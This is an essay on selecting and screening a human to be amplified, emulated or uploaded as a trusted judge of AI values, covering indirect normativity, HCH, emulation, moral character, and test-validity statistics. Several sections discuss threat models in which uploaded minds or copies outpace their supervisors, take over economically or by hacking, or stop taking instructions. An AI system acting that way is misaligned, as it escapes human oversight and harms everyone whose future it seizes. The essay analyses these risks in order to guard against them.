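# Choosing and Screening a Person to Be Amplified or Uploaded as a Trusted Judge

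## What amplifying or uploading a judge means

A trusted judge is a person whose judgement an AI system or an institution would treat as the standard of what is good or permitted. AI researchers became interested in the idea because a machine that pursues goals very effectively has to be given a goal, and nobody has managed to write down human values in a form that such a machine could safely pursue. Philosophers still disagree about which method of ethics is right, let alone about its results. One alternative is to choose a person and have the machine work out what that person would approve of.

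An ordinary person has too little time and knowledge to settle everything a powerful AI might need settled, so the proposals extend what the person can do. Amplification means extending someone's judgement with many copies of them, a lot of time or machine assistants, so that it can answer questions the person couldn't answer alone. Emulation, or uploading, means making a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. "The role" means the position of trusted judge and the power that comes with it, which varies greatly between proposals.

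### Christiano's 2012 proposal

Indirect normativity means defining an AI's goal by what some process of reflection would conclude. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of an AI whose values are whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), turned the idea into a precise definition, which goes roughly as follows.

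1. Collect high-resolution data about one real person's brain. Let H be the simplest mathematical system that would match the data, as *Superintelligence 21*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, puts it. H is a virtual human.
2. Define an imaginary environment, T, in which H has the use of a computer with no limit on speed or memory. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, will serve.
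3. Let H reflect in T on what is good, for centuries if need be. H may make copies of himself, create colleagues and simulate whole worlds along the way.
4. Call whatever H finally settles on U. U is a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the AI adopts it as its goal.

The AI only has to reason about how steps 3 and 4 would come out, since nobody ever carries them out. A critical essay, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is easy to define and impractical to count, but which a mathematician can estimate fairly well. Similarly, an AI might conclude that H would never endorse torture long before it could say anything about H's subtler opinions.

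Even that modest conclusion requires some understanding of H. Suppose the designers gave the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would still specify the same U, and any human could still say that U probably forbids torture, but the AI could not infer this from the definition. An early AI may find raw brain data almost as hard to interpret. It could rely on what people already understand about one another, or ask them, but then its first picture of the chosen person would be second-hand.

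Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal to clear a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and not obviously bring about something terrible. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. The goal was attractive because, if catastrophe is close, it makes sense to work on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone who has centuries to do it.

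H might no longer be a fit judge after those centuries. A man shut in a box for life and ordered to answer a moral question may go mad, or give the wrong answer out of spite. H is better off, since he has unlimited computing power and can begin by building pleasant surroundings and finding company. But he would also soon realise that he was living in a hypothetical situation, and might come to care more about hypothetical people than he used to. With any pleasure available on demand, he might never answer the question. And if he turned out to be fundamentally selfish, he could direct the AI to serve the simulated people inside T and neglect the living ones outside.

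How much it matters who H is depends on whether reflection converges. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the possible utility functions to a landscape of hills. There might be one summit that every traveller would eventually see and head for, in which case almost anyone would do as the starting point. Or travellers might stop on a hill near where they set out, in which case the choice of H matters a great deal. The essay does not consider the first possibility certain enough to bet the future on, and adds that an AI that optimizes very hard for a nearly right goal can end up very far from the right one. This caution seems correct, because convergence is a conjecture about how people would reflect under conditions that we have never observed and cannot produce.

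The same essay points out that after a person is chosen, someone must still decide what the model of their brain will leave out. A modeller might drop hunger because it makes people less charitable and muddles their thinking, but a mind that has never been hungry may lose some of its sympathy for those who are. Each such decision is therefore an ethical one, even if it looks technical. The essay predicts that the choice of brain will be extremely controversial, and objects to having a "philosopher-sovereign" at all. It tentatively favours pooling many brains, perhaps everyone's, which is closer to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea of acting on what humanity together would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Pooling would make the outcome depend much less on any one person's character, but it would require deciding how to combine people who disagree.

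### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano later described a second kind of amplified judge, which he named HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself, as the process does. Beth Barnes, a researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), explained the underlying idea that a good answer to a question is the one a human would give after more thought and with more resources.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as she would if she could consult the machine. Suppose Ann has to say whether a town should build a dam. She asks the machine how likely the dam is to burst and, separately, how many families would have to move. A simulated Ann takes the first question. She has the machine too, so she can ask it about the rock under the site and the record of similar dams, and more simulated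 Anns answer those questions. The questions branch into a tree, each Ann does a modest amount of work, and the answers pass back up to the original Ann.

Eventually an Ann has to answer without help. If every Ann only passes her question along, the definition doesn't determine a single answer, because many different sets of answers would satisfy it, and some of them could be bad. Nobody knows whether many short spells of thinking can achieve what one long one can. Christiano's hope requires that hard questions can be broken into pieces small enough for one sitting, and some questions may not break down that way.

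No computer can run an endless tree of people, so Arbital also gives versions that someone could build. The first uses a prediction algorithm P, and defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The second uses a learning algorithm that searches for the output the human will score highest, and the same algorithm helps the human score. The third uses a market's estimates. None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it uses, and Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable.

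Nor was he sure that they would go on reflecting the person's judgement. He hoped that at best they would agree with the person's enlightened judgement, and he attached a condition in brackets: at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". The brackets make the condition look smaller than it is. Ann sits at every point of the tree. If she is careless with statistics, so is the Ann who gathers the figures, and so is the Ann above who ought to catch the mistake. Caution has a cost too, because a guarded person makes for a less capable system, though one more likely to serve her interests. An Ann who refuses to hear out a strange argument is harder to mislead, and she will also miss the strange arguments that happen to be right. Christiano left it open whether even a prudent person can have both safety and capability. (What prudence and wisdom would have to consist of here is a further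 problem.)

### Emulation, and why copies matter

An emulation is a program that actually runs, whereas H and the simulated Anns can be just parts of a definition or things a machine predicts. Nobody has yet emulated a human being. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon describes emulation as copying a specific person so exactly that the copy has the same behaviour and goals, and even the same voice when it speaks in a simulated world.

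The owner of an uploaded mind can copy it onto every suitable computer available, as fast as copying software. The owner can also save the mind when it is most productive and restore that state when its mood or opinions change. The mind thinks faster on faster hardware. Copies of one person may also find it easier to work together than strangers do.

Salamon illustrates what speed alone could do with the race to build a nuclear bomb, in which the United States was about four years ahead of the next country. If the leader in a future race had a similar head start and emulations that ran a thousand times faster than a brain, the emulations would have four thousand years of working time. She would like those years to go into careful safety measures. On balance she thought, with some hesitation, that emulation would improve humanity's chances, partly because a copied human is better understood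 than an artificial mind designed from scratch. However, the emulations would have just as much time to work on a plan of their own.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a commentary on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, draws a darker conclusion from the same two facts. Because an uploaded brain could be both sped up and copied, it could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and the rest of humanity would be unlikely to keep up. In Hanson's book, some biological humans live on at the margins, on income from their investments. The commentary considers this too optimistic, because minds that clever would probably find a way to take that income too.

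### Four versions of the role

These proposals put the chosen person in very different positions, so it helps to separate four of them by how much the person can do.

In the weakest version, the judge is a hypothetical adviser, like H, whom nobody ever runs. He cannot seize or enjoy anything. His character affects the world only through the conclusions an AI attributes to him after as much reflection and help as he could want. If reflection converges, much of what was peculiar to him will have disappeared by then. This all assumes that he remains an adviser whose conclusions people are free to examine and reject. An AI that pursues U without restriction gives H's values complete control of the future, even though H never exists. For selectors (the people or procedure that choose who takes the role), that case belongs with the rulers discussed below.

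A judge consulted on single questions has more influence, because her answers take effect one at a time, without centuries of reflection to refine them. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a hypothetical function J that returns the right answer to any question. One could then build a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and does it. To save the judge's time, the machine asks the real person for help 1% of the time and otherwise predicts what she would have said. These checks can reveal errors in the machine's predictions, but not errors in her judgment. A prejudice that would do limited harm in one official now affects every decision the machine makes. Still, other people choose what to ask her, and they can compare her answers with other evidence or stop asking.

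With a working population of copies, the person begins to act. The copies have jobs, remember yesterday and can talk to each other. If they run at a thousand times human speed, a supervisor who checks on them every morning sees them only once every two years and nine months of their time, which is long enough for them to change their minds about many things, including the supervisor. Ordinary organisations get some protection from the differences between their members. If the director proposes something monstrous, somebody in accounts may object or go to the newspapers. In an office staffed by copies of one person, the accountant has the same character as the colleagues who would go along with the director. The selectors therefore have to get a single choice right, whereas an ordinary employer can spread the risk over hundreds of hires.

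A sole ruler has no supervisor. Salamon warns that a clan of copies of one upload could take over, by economic means or by hacking. Human tyrants grow old and die, and their successors sometimes undo what they did. A digital mind need not die, and a digital ruler could return to a saved state to keep the goals it had when it took control. Any flaw the selectors missed would then be permanent. Even mild vanity, which is tolerable in an adviser whom others can ignore, could shape everyone's life.

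A person chosen for one of these positions can easily end up in another. People who find a judge reliable will ask her more and harder questions, until her answers settle most things that matter. A population of copies hired to do safety research already has most of what it would need to stop taking instructions, because it is fast and numerous. Selectors who think they are filling a modest post may be choosing a ruler, so it would be rash to screen candidates only for the advertised post.

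They have to choose the person beforehand, using evidence from a life in which the candidate had ordinary power or none. Gaining power may change that person, so it is unclear whether anyone can identify the right candidate in advance.

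## What the chosen person would need to be like

Selectors need more specific criteria for a trusted judge than "a good person." People who are admirable in one respect are often weak in another, and a single weakness in an amplified judge could do a great deal of harm. At least six qualities seem worth looking for.

1. Absence of malice. The person doesn't want others to suffer. Malice differs from selfishness: a malicious person will pay to see a rival hurt, while a selfish one will hurt the rival only if it is profitable.
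2. Integrity under temptation. The person keeps doing what they think is right when doing otherwise would bring a large reward and nobody would find out.
3. Competence at moral and philosophical reasoning. The person can find the flaw in an argument, notice when two of their convictions conflict, and work out which should give way.
4. Stability of mind. The person's character and judgement would survive very long reflection, isolation or the company of their own copies. A stable person can still change their mind for good reasons.
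5. Resistance to manipulation. Nobody can steer the person's verdicts by flattery, pressure or a clever falsehood.
6. Willingness to hand power back. The person gives up the role once it has served its purpose, or once a better way of deciding is available.

Absence of malice probably deserves the most attention, because a cruel ruler could do more harm than a kind one could do good. In a 2023 note in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a related point about bargaining. Suppose that 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, the other 99% would create Heaven, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Making a randomly chosen person sole ruler would then have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than having neither Heaven nor Hell. These figures are invented, but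 anyone who thinks the true ratio is roughly that large should put more effort into keeping out cruel candidates than into finding brilliant ones.

### Good people who would be bad judges

Maria runs a hospice and is kind to everyone there. She has twice lent her savings to a man who invented a daughter in need of an operation. As a judge, she would want the best for everybody, but she would adopt the last speaker's view of what that was.

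Suppose Helen, a philosopher, has written the best defence of impartial ethics in a generation and can explain exactly why her own comfort counts for no more than a stranger's. She also leaves her marking to her colleagues and hasn't visited her mother in four years. If she had centuries to reflect, she might produce an excellent theory of the good and still arrange the future to suit herself. More time and more copies of her could even make her worse, since she is already skilled at finding respectable arguments for what she wants.

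Samuel has kept a town's accounts honestly for thirty years, and every cheque has needed two other signatures. He may be just as honest without them. He wishes nobody harm, but if he alone controlled the money he might borrow a little for a few days, and neither the selectors nor Samuel can be sure he wouldn't.

Ruth, a fair and clever magistrate, decided after one winter alone in a cottage that the neighbours were moving her fences. She recovered within a week of coming home, but Christiano's hypothetical reflector would be away for much longer than a winter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that a simulated brain's moral views might eventually settle, but that this could depend on the environment, for instance on whether it includes periodic "stress-test" events. So selectors would need to know how Ruth would behave under conditions nobody has yet experienced.

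Omar governs an island as regent for a boy king, and governs it better than anyone before him. When the king turns eighteen, Omar thinks the king needs another year of schooling, and he is right. He thinks the same the following year, and is right again. Omar never seizes power or breaks a law, and each delay is reasonable, but the king may grow old without ruling. Asking Omar beforehand whether he intends to step down would not reveal this problem, because he sincerely intends to.

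### The sincere zealot

Daniel gives away half his wages, nurses the sick and, as far as anyone remembers, has never lied. He believes that God will punish unbelievers forever. By that belief, a government that forced everyone into his church would be doing them an enormous kindness, whatever harm it did them in this life. He would force people to join, though he would take no pleasure in it and would weep as he did it.

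Daniel has no malice, and he could answer every question on a test for dark personality traits truthfully and pass. He isn't stupid either, because if the punishment really were endless, almost any finite suffering would be worth accepting to avoid it. His virtues make him more dangerous, because nobody can bribe him, flatter him or wear him down, and he will not hand power to people who would let souls be lost. Integrity, stability and resistance to manipulation make a person more effective at pursuing whatever they already believe in, so selectors should want these traits only in a judge with sound values.

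Daniel lacks the willingness to treat his deepest convictions as possibly mistaken. Moral competence includes this willingness, though many clever people lack it. It is also hard to screen for, because the selectors may share the candidate's convictions. In an Arbital thought experiment, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence to give everyone a glorious death in combat. A Greek selector would not have considered a candidate with that ambition a zealot. Selectors today would find it easy to reject a zealot whose convictions they don't share, but they might well appoint one who agrees with them.

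### Whether the person matters at all

Some writers think the choice of person should hardly affect the outcome. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) that a small group may have to use a powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, but that it would be wrong for the group to decide how the future goes. Once the immediate danger is over, the group should pass that question to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth, and make no lasting decisions in a hurry. He thinks a modern society that fixed its values forever would make the same mistake as Romans who had fixed theirs two thousand years ago. If you are doing the job correctly, he writes, "it shouldn't matter who does the job", because careful people should end up in much the same place wherever they start.

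Soares guesses that an AI that works out what he alone would want after ideal reflection would get the same results, or nearly the same, as one that does this for all humanity together. His reason is that his own idealised self would probably decide to consult everyone else's. But he also says that he cares about fairness and about humanity's ability to choose its own future. If Helen were in his place, her idealised self might consult nobody. The argument therefore shows at most that one person who would do the job properly is as good as another, and selectors still have to find such a person.

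Soares suspects that some human uploads could create a great future if allowed to make many copies of themselves, but that most wouldn't. The two opinions are consistent, since few people may actually do properly a job that anyone could. If he is right, the sixth quality on the list can partly make up for the lack of others. A judge who reliably hands the decision on doesn't need to be a moral genius, but she needs enough sense to recognise a good process and enough resistance to fraud to keep Maria's visitor from designing it.

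Soares is more hopeful about the people likely to find themselves in this position. He thinks anyone competent enough to prevent the catastrophe is more likely than average to see the temptation and guard against it. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own views on the future. That is mildly encouraging, but it only shows what people say before they have power, in a community that respects them for saying it.

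A critic in the comments below the essay calls the claim about careful people "literally false". The critic argues that different starting points may lead to different final values, even for one person, and that no procedure for letting values develop is neutral. Existing values can be extended in several directions, and they don't determine which is the true continuation. Choosing a procedure requires standards, which are also preferences, so the fingerprints stay on the future whatever the chosen person does. The critic finds this acceptable, as long as everyone admits it.

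A defender of the essay replies that people would converge on the questions that matter. They would mostly agree that enslaving people is wrong, and they don't need to agree on whether chocolate or vanilla ice cream is better, because each can have their own. Even a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian (someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter) might come to agree, since in the defender's opinion Catholicism is false and believers have to avoid certain true thoughts to keep their faith. The defender adds that the universe is large enough for people with different tastes to live differently.

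This works better for preferences about ice cream than for Daniel's. If his religion is false, free reflection might well lead him to give it up. But he believes that doubt endangers his soul, so he has a strong reason to refuse that kind of reflection, and a judge in Christiano's imaginary environment could arrange his surroundings to avoid it. A large universe doesn't help either, because Daniel objects to how other people live. As a comment on Arbital's page points out, many people have preferences about the world as well as about their own lives, and the preferences about the world are the ones that conflict.

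### Which idealised version of the person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that "an idealised version of you" picks out any one person, a difficulty that arises even with only one candidate. He has long been sympathetic, though, to the popular view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed the counterpart of this view for humanity as a whole.

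He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Should your idealised self read it? You might call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel, but you would call it insight afterwards. You could know every fact about the novel and still not know which of your desires to keep. Two fully informed versions of you might also end up wanting different things because they read books and met people in a different order.

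Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which idealisation should count, and finds trouble with each.

- Find a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they happen to want. But if it calls for empathy, say, or for calm over passion, someone has made a value judgement that the facts alone don't support.
- Let the actual person choose. Actual people have conflicting wishes about how to reflect, and may choose badly. Daniel would choose a way of reflecting that protected his faith.
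- Let the idealised person choose. This is circular, like using the best voting system to pick the best voting system. Almost any process can pass the test of its own approval, since a thorough brainwashing would leave its victim grateful for it.

If Carlsmith is right, selectors who choose Maria are choosing only a starting point, and the people who design her reflection will determine much of the values she ends up with. The selectors can't check the design by asking the later Maria whether she is glad of the changes, because she almost certainly will be.

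What the selectors know about Maria also becomes less useful the more she changes. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* treats the gap between a person's wishes and their idealised wishes as a distance that depends on how easily one could explain the result to the person. Carlsmith describes a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors and warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith cannot tell whether this version has seen something precious or lost his way. The selectors' evidence about Maria comes from the hospice, where she has never had to judge a question like this.

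Character may still matter a lot. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing helium, and most of them might be better guides than he is now. So even if Maria has no single final verdict, the range of verdicts she could reach may be much better than the range a cruel person could reach. This seems plausible for small amounts of reflection, but less so for centuries of it.

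Carlsmith suggests treating idealised selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply refuse to follow that self. Refusal is possible only while the idealised self remains an adviser, which is a strong reason against building an unrestricted AI around any single person, however carefully chosen.

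### Philosophers who don't represent us

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, an AI theorist, discussed this problem with Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy. Wyeth had proposed emulating many people, rather than a single ruler, as a way to avoid extinction from advanced AI. Dai feared that some of the uploads would never work out what they ought to want, and would then do terrible things with the resources of whole stars or waste most of what the future could contain. Wyeth replied that many people already fail to work it out. At worst, he said, the first few batches should be people chosen for philosophical competence before uploading, so that no early misconception becomes permanent.

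Dai agreed that this would relieve his worry, but thought that many people would then oppose the plan because the candidates' views wouldn't represent humanity's, or their own. For example, he said that philosophical competence is strongly correlated with atheism or causes it, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented among the first uploads.

If competence causes atheism because good reasoning leads there, the candidates are unrepresentative in the way that doctors are unrepresentative in their opinions about disease. If atheists just happen to be more common among people who study philosophy, a test of competence would also bring in their other opinions, which nobody would have justified. Selectors can't tell from a correlation which explanation is true. Religious people could reasonably object in either case, since they would have to take the selectors' word for it. Philosophy also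 has few agreed results to mark an examination against, so selectors may rate candidates as competent for agreeing with them.

Dai considered careful selection "somewhat ok", but a lot scarier than his preferred plan, which is to pause AI until people understand how philosophical problems get solved. One of his reasons was that power corrupts. Another, which he raised only as a possibility, was that selfish values might be correct, or might be where reasoning tends to lead. If so, competence would be a danger rather than a safeguard, because an excellent philosopher could reason her way out of kindness, and Helen would be an early example of what to expect.

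The two men also want different things from the plan. Wyeth doesn't believe in "correct" values, and he worries more about everyone dying than about wasting 10 or 20 per cent of the future's potential. For his purposes, a decent person with no special gift for philosophy might be good enough. Dai thinks that there may be right answers and that missing them could ruin almost everything, so he considers philosophical competence nearly essential. Selectors would have to take a side to decide how much of it to require.

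### What impartiality would ask of one person

No one can share everyone's opinions, so a judge's impartiality depends on how she treats opinions she doesn't share. At a minimum, she shouldn't have the AI do only what she and her friends would want, which Arbital describes as being jerks to everyone else. Arbital compares the alternative to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither will let the other's figure be put into the AI, but both can accept a method for finding the answer. An impartial judge would similarly support a fair method before knowing its result, and stand by it if the result disappointed her.

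Standing by the method is hard because there are good reasons to check its result before acting on it. The method may contain a mistake, which would be better found before an all-powerful machine carries out the instructions. But if the Greeks had checked, they would have been horrified to find so few glorious deaths and might have started correcting the answer. Arbital suggests a compromise in which one person looks at the result and says only "proceed" or "stop". To keep any further information from getting out, the volunteer might sit in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". The volunteer needs sound judgement and some integrity, but cannot steer the future towards a favourite outcome. However, the explosives give a volunteer who wants to live a strong reason to say "proceed" even if the result is bad.

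Impartiality rules out a judge who favours herself, but an impartial judge still has to decide whose interests count and how much. A comment on the page lists some of the options: equal weight for every living person, weight according to present influence, a share for everyone who has ever lived, a share for future people, or a share for every creature whose wishes we could plausibly work out. The commenter then imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to behave decently. He could divide everything equally among living people or leave everything as it is, and people would justifiably object to either.

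It also doesn't oblige her to accept whatever everyone else wants. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would happily keep artificial minds as slaves. A judge who followed the majority would then be authorising slavery. The proposed safeguard gives the people who contributed to the project a veto over the result for humanity, based on their idealised wishes. If they veto it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would act alone and without concern for others if given unchecked power. If they also veto the second result, the AI shuts down.

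The rule for leaving people out would also make a reasonable test for a judge. Its detailed version excludes anyone who, with unchecked power, "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". Helen would fail this test, but Daniel would pass on a lenient reading because he cares about other people's welfare more than almost anyone. Selectors should insist on the strict reading, under which a judge must also want to know what those people would choose for themselves.

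## How much any screening test can reveal

Any method of screening out people like Helen, whether a questionnaire, an interview or a year's trial, will sometimes pass a dangerous candidate and sometimes reject a harmless one. Three numbers determine how much selectors can trust a pass.

- The base rate is the share of candidates who have the dangerous trait before any test.
- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous candidates whom the test catches.
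- Specificity is the share of harmless candidates whom the test passes.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of the rest. It rejects 8 dangerous candidates and 99 harmless ones. Of the 893 people who pass, 2 are dangerous, so the test cuts the selectors' risk of choosing a dangerous person from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 450.

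Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 are dangerous. The same test misses 40 of them and passes 720 of the 800 harmless candidates, so 40 of the 760 people who pass, or 5.3%, are dangerous. Someone picked blindly from the first group would be about five times less likely to be dangerous than someone who had passed the test in the second. Selectors might therefore gain more from finding a better group of candidates than from finding a better test. But they would have to know which kind of group they had, and nobody knows how many people would turn out to be dangerous in this role. (A call for volunteers might well raise the share.)

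### Bayes' rule

Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

P(dangerous, given a pass) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c]

In the first example, this is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.891), or 0.2%. The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a passing candidate is dangerous equal the original odds multiplied by (1 − s)/c, which here is 0.2/0.9. A pass on this test divides the odds of danger by 4.5, whatever they were before, and a fail multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8.

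If the selectors give a second test of the same quality, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, they can divide by 4.5 again. In the group with 200 dangerous candidates, 8 of them and 648 of the others would pass both tests, so the risk among those who pass would fall to 1.2%. But the mistakes are probably related. A candidate who charmed the first interviewer will probably charm the second too, so the second pass would tell the selectors very little.

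### Polygraphs and spies

American security agencies have a similar problem, since they want to find a few spies among many loyal staff. One of their tools is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the chance that the test rates a random spy as more suspicious than a random loyal employee. The committee thought real polygraph screening would do worse.

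The results depend on where the examiners set the pass mark. With a strict pass mark, 8 of the 10 spies fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees, about 200 for each spy caught. With a lenient one, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 spies pass. The lenient pass mark classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but declaring everybody loyal without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. The committee concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

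Even the evidence for moderate accuracy came from problems easier than screening. All 57 studies that the committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. A question about an incident, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", has a clear answer, but a screening question such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" is much vaguer, and an honest person might worry about a half-remembered conversation. Screening job applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to infer future conduct from past conduct of a different kind, such as future spying from past drug use. The National Research Council found no explicit, plausible theory connecting the two. The selectors of a trusted judge would have to make an even larger inference, from how someone behaved in ordinary life to how they would behave with powers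 that nobody has ever had.

The committee said that if agencies use the polygraph for screening at all, they should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for dismissal. Doctors often follow a cheap test with a more accurate one, but no more accurate test exists to follow the polygraph, or to follow any test for future tyranny. Before the committee finished, Congress directed the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, to revamp its polygraph programme, taking the committee's findings into account. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the programme to abolishing it.

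The committee's verdict applies only partly to choosing a judge. It rested in part on the harm of ruining loyal people's careers, whereas selectors who need only one person can reject nine out of ten harmless candidates and still have plenty left. Suppose that scores on the 0.90 test follow two bell curves of equal width, one for dangerous people and one for harmless people. A pass mark strict enough to reject 90% of the harmless candidates would let through only about 0.1% of the dangerous ones. Passing would then divide the odds that a candidate is dangerous by about 100, compared with 4.5 for the invented test.

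However, this assumes that nobody has learned to beat the test. The committee warned that people can deliberately alter every response the polygraph measures, and that serious spies have the strongest reasons to learn how. If 2% of dangerous candidates could pass however strict the mark, a pass at this strict mark would divide the odds that a candidate is dangerous by less than 5. A mark that only 1% of harmless candidates could reach would remove nearly all the harmless people and leave the practised liars, so someone who passed would be about twice as likely to be dangerous as someone picked at random.

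The committee also worried that officials might trust the polygraph too much and relax their other precautions. When choosing a judge, this could mean giving up a veto or a supervisor because the candidate did well on a test, and everyone might then be less safe than if there had been no test.

### Picking the best candidate

Picking the best candidate requires a test to identify one person correctly, whereas screening out only requires it to sort candidates into two groups, and the order among those who pass matters little. The usual measure of how well a test predicts is the validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and the later behaviour they are meant to predict. A coefficient of 0 means the scores have no straight-line relationship with the behaviour, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

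Suppose that 100 candidates take a test of judgement with a validity of 0.3, and the selectors appoint the top scorer. Assume that both the scores and the real quality follow bell curves, and measure both in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. (About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean.)

1. The highest of 100 scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.
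2. On average, only 0.3 of this lead carries over to the real quality. The top scorer should therefore be about 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above the candidates' mean.
3. People with the same score still differ in the real quality, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95.

The uncertainty in step 3 is larger than the lead in step 2, so the winner has roughly a one in five chance of being below average. The candidate with the best judgement would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the selectors don't know who that is. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's expected lead only from 0.75 to 0.97 standard deviations.

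Choosing the most impressive candidate after screening can also cancel the benefit of the screening. In the first example, 2 of the 893 people who passed were dangerous. Suppose the selectors appoint whoever interviews best, and charm makes each dangerous candidate ten times as likely to win as each harmless one. The chance of a dangerous appointment is then 20/911, or 2.2%, more than twice the risk of picking at random from the original 1,000. So after screening, selectors should rank people only on qualities that dangerous candidates are no better at displaying than harmless ones.

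### How well hiring methods work

A validity of 0.3 is about what employers can expect from a good selection method. For many years they relied on a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put several methods at around 0.5. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most of these figures were too high.

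They objected mainly to the way many earlier reviews corrected for range restriction. If a firm hires only applicants in the top half on an ability test, and later compares their scores with their supervisors' ratings, it has no ratings for the low scorers, so the correlation is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists correct for this by raising the correlation, in this case by about 67%. But in about 80% of validity studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees, whom the firm had usually hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues calculated that these employees' scores would normally be at least 90% as spread out as applicants' scores, so a correction of more than about 10% would rarely be right. Those reviews had applied the large correction to both kinds of study.

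The 2022 estimates also drew on newer studies, and the team added some details in Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions. Biodata means questions about a person's past. Here, each answer is scored by how well earlier workers who gave it later performed. The last column uses the new estimates in the calculation for the top scorer of 100.

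| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Chance that the top scorer of 100 is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 13% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 14% |
| Biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 16% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 19% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 21% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 31% |
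| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 43% |

These are averages, and results differ a lot between workplaces. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of the validity as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24. At the low end (0.18), the top scorer of 100 would have about a one in three chance of being below average, and at the high end about one in fifty. A cautious employer might prefer biodata, which has a slightly lower average validity but a higher low end (0.26). Combining six methods raises the validity to 0.61, which would reduce the top scorer's chance of being below average to about 3%.

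Anyone selecting a trusted judge will struggle to reproduce these results, because the strongest methods are all specific to a job. Biodata requires records of many people who have already done the work, and a work sample requires a piece of the work for candidates to try. Nobody has held this role, so there are no records, and any sample of the work would leave out the power that comes with it.

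### The dispute over the new estimates

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* to what they took to be advice against correcting studies of existing employees. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that it supports correction whenever the necessary information exists. Reviews of many old studies typically lack that information, and the team expects that omitting the correction usually makes the estimate only a little too low.

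*A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* also answered critics who thought that corrections drawn from studies of applicants could apply to employees. Some later evidence suggests that testing existing employees does little to distort validity estimates. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compared employees with applicants at two large financial institutions, using the same test and the same measure of performance. The applicant groups had no range restriction, and the test's validity for them did not differ significantly from its validity for employees.

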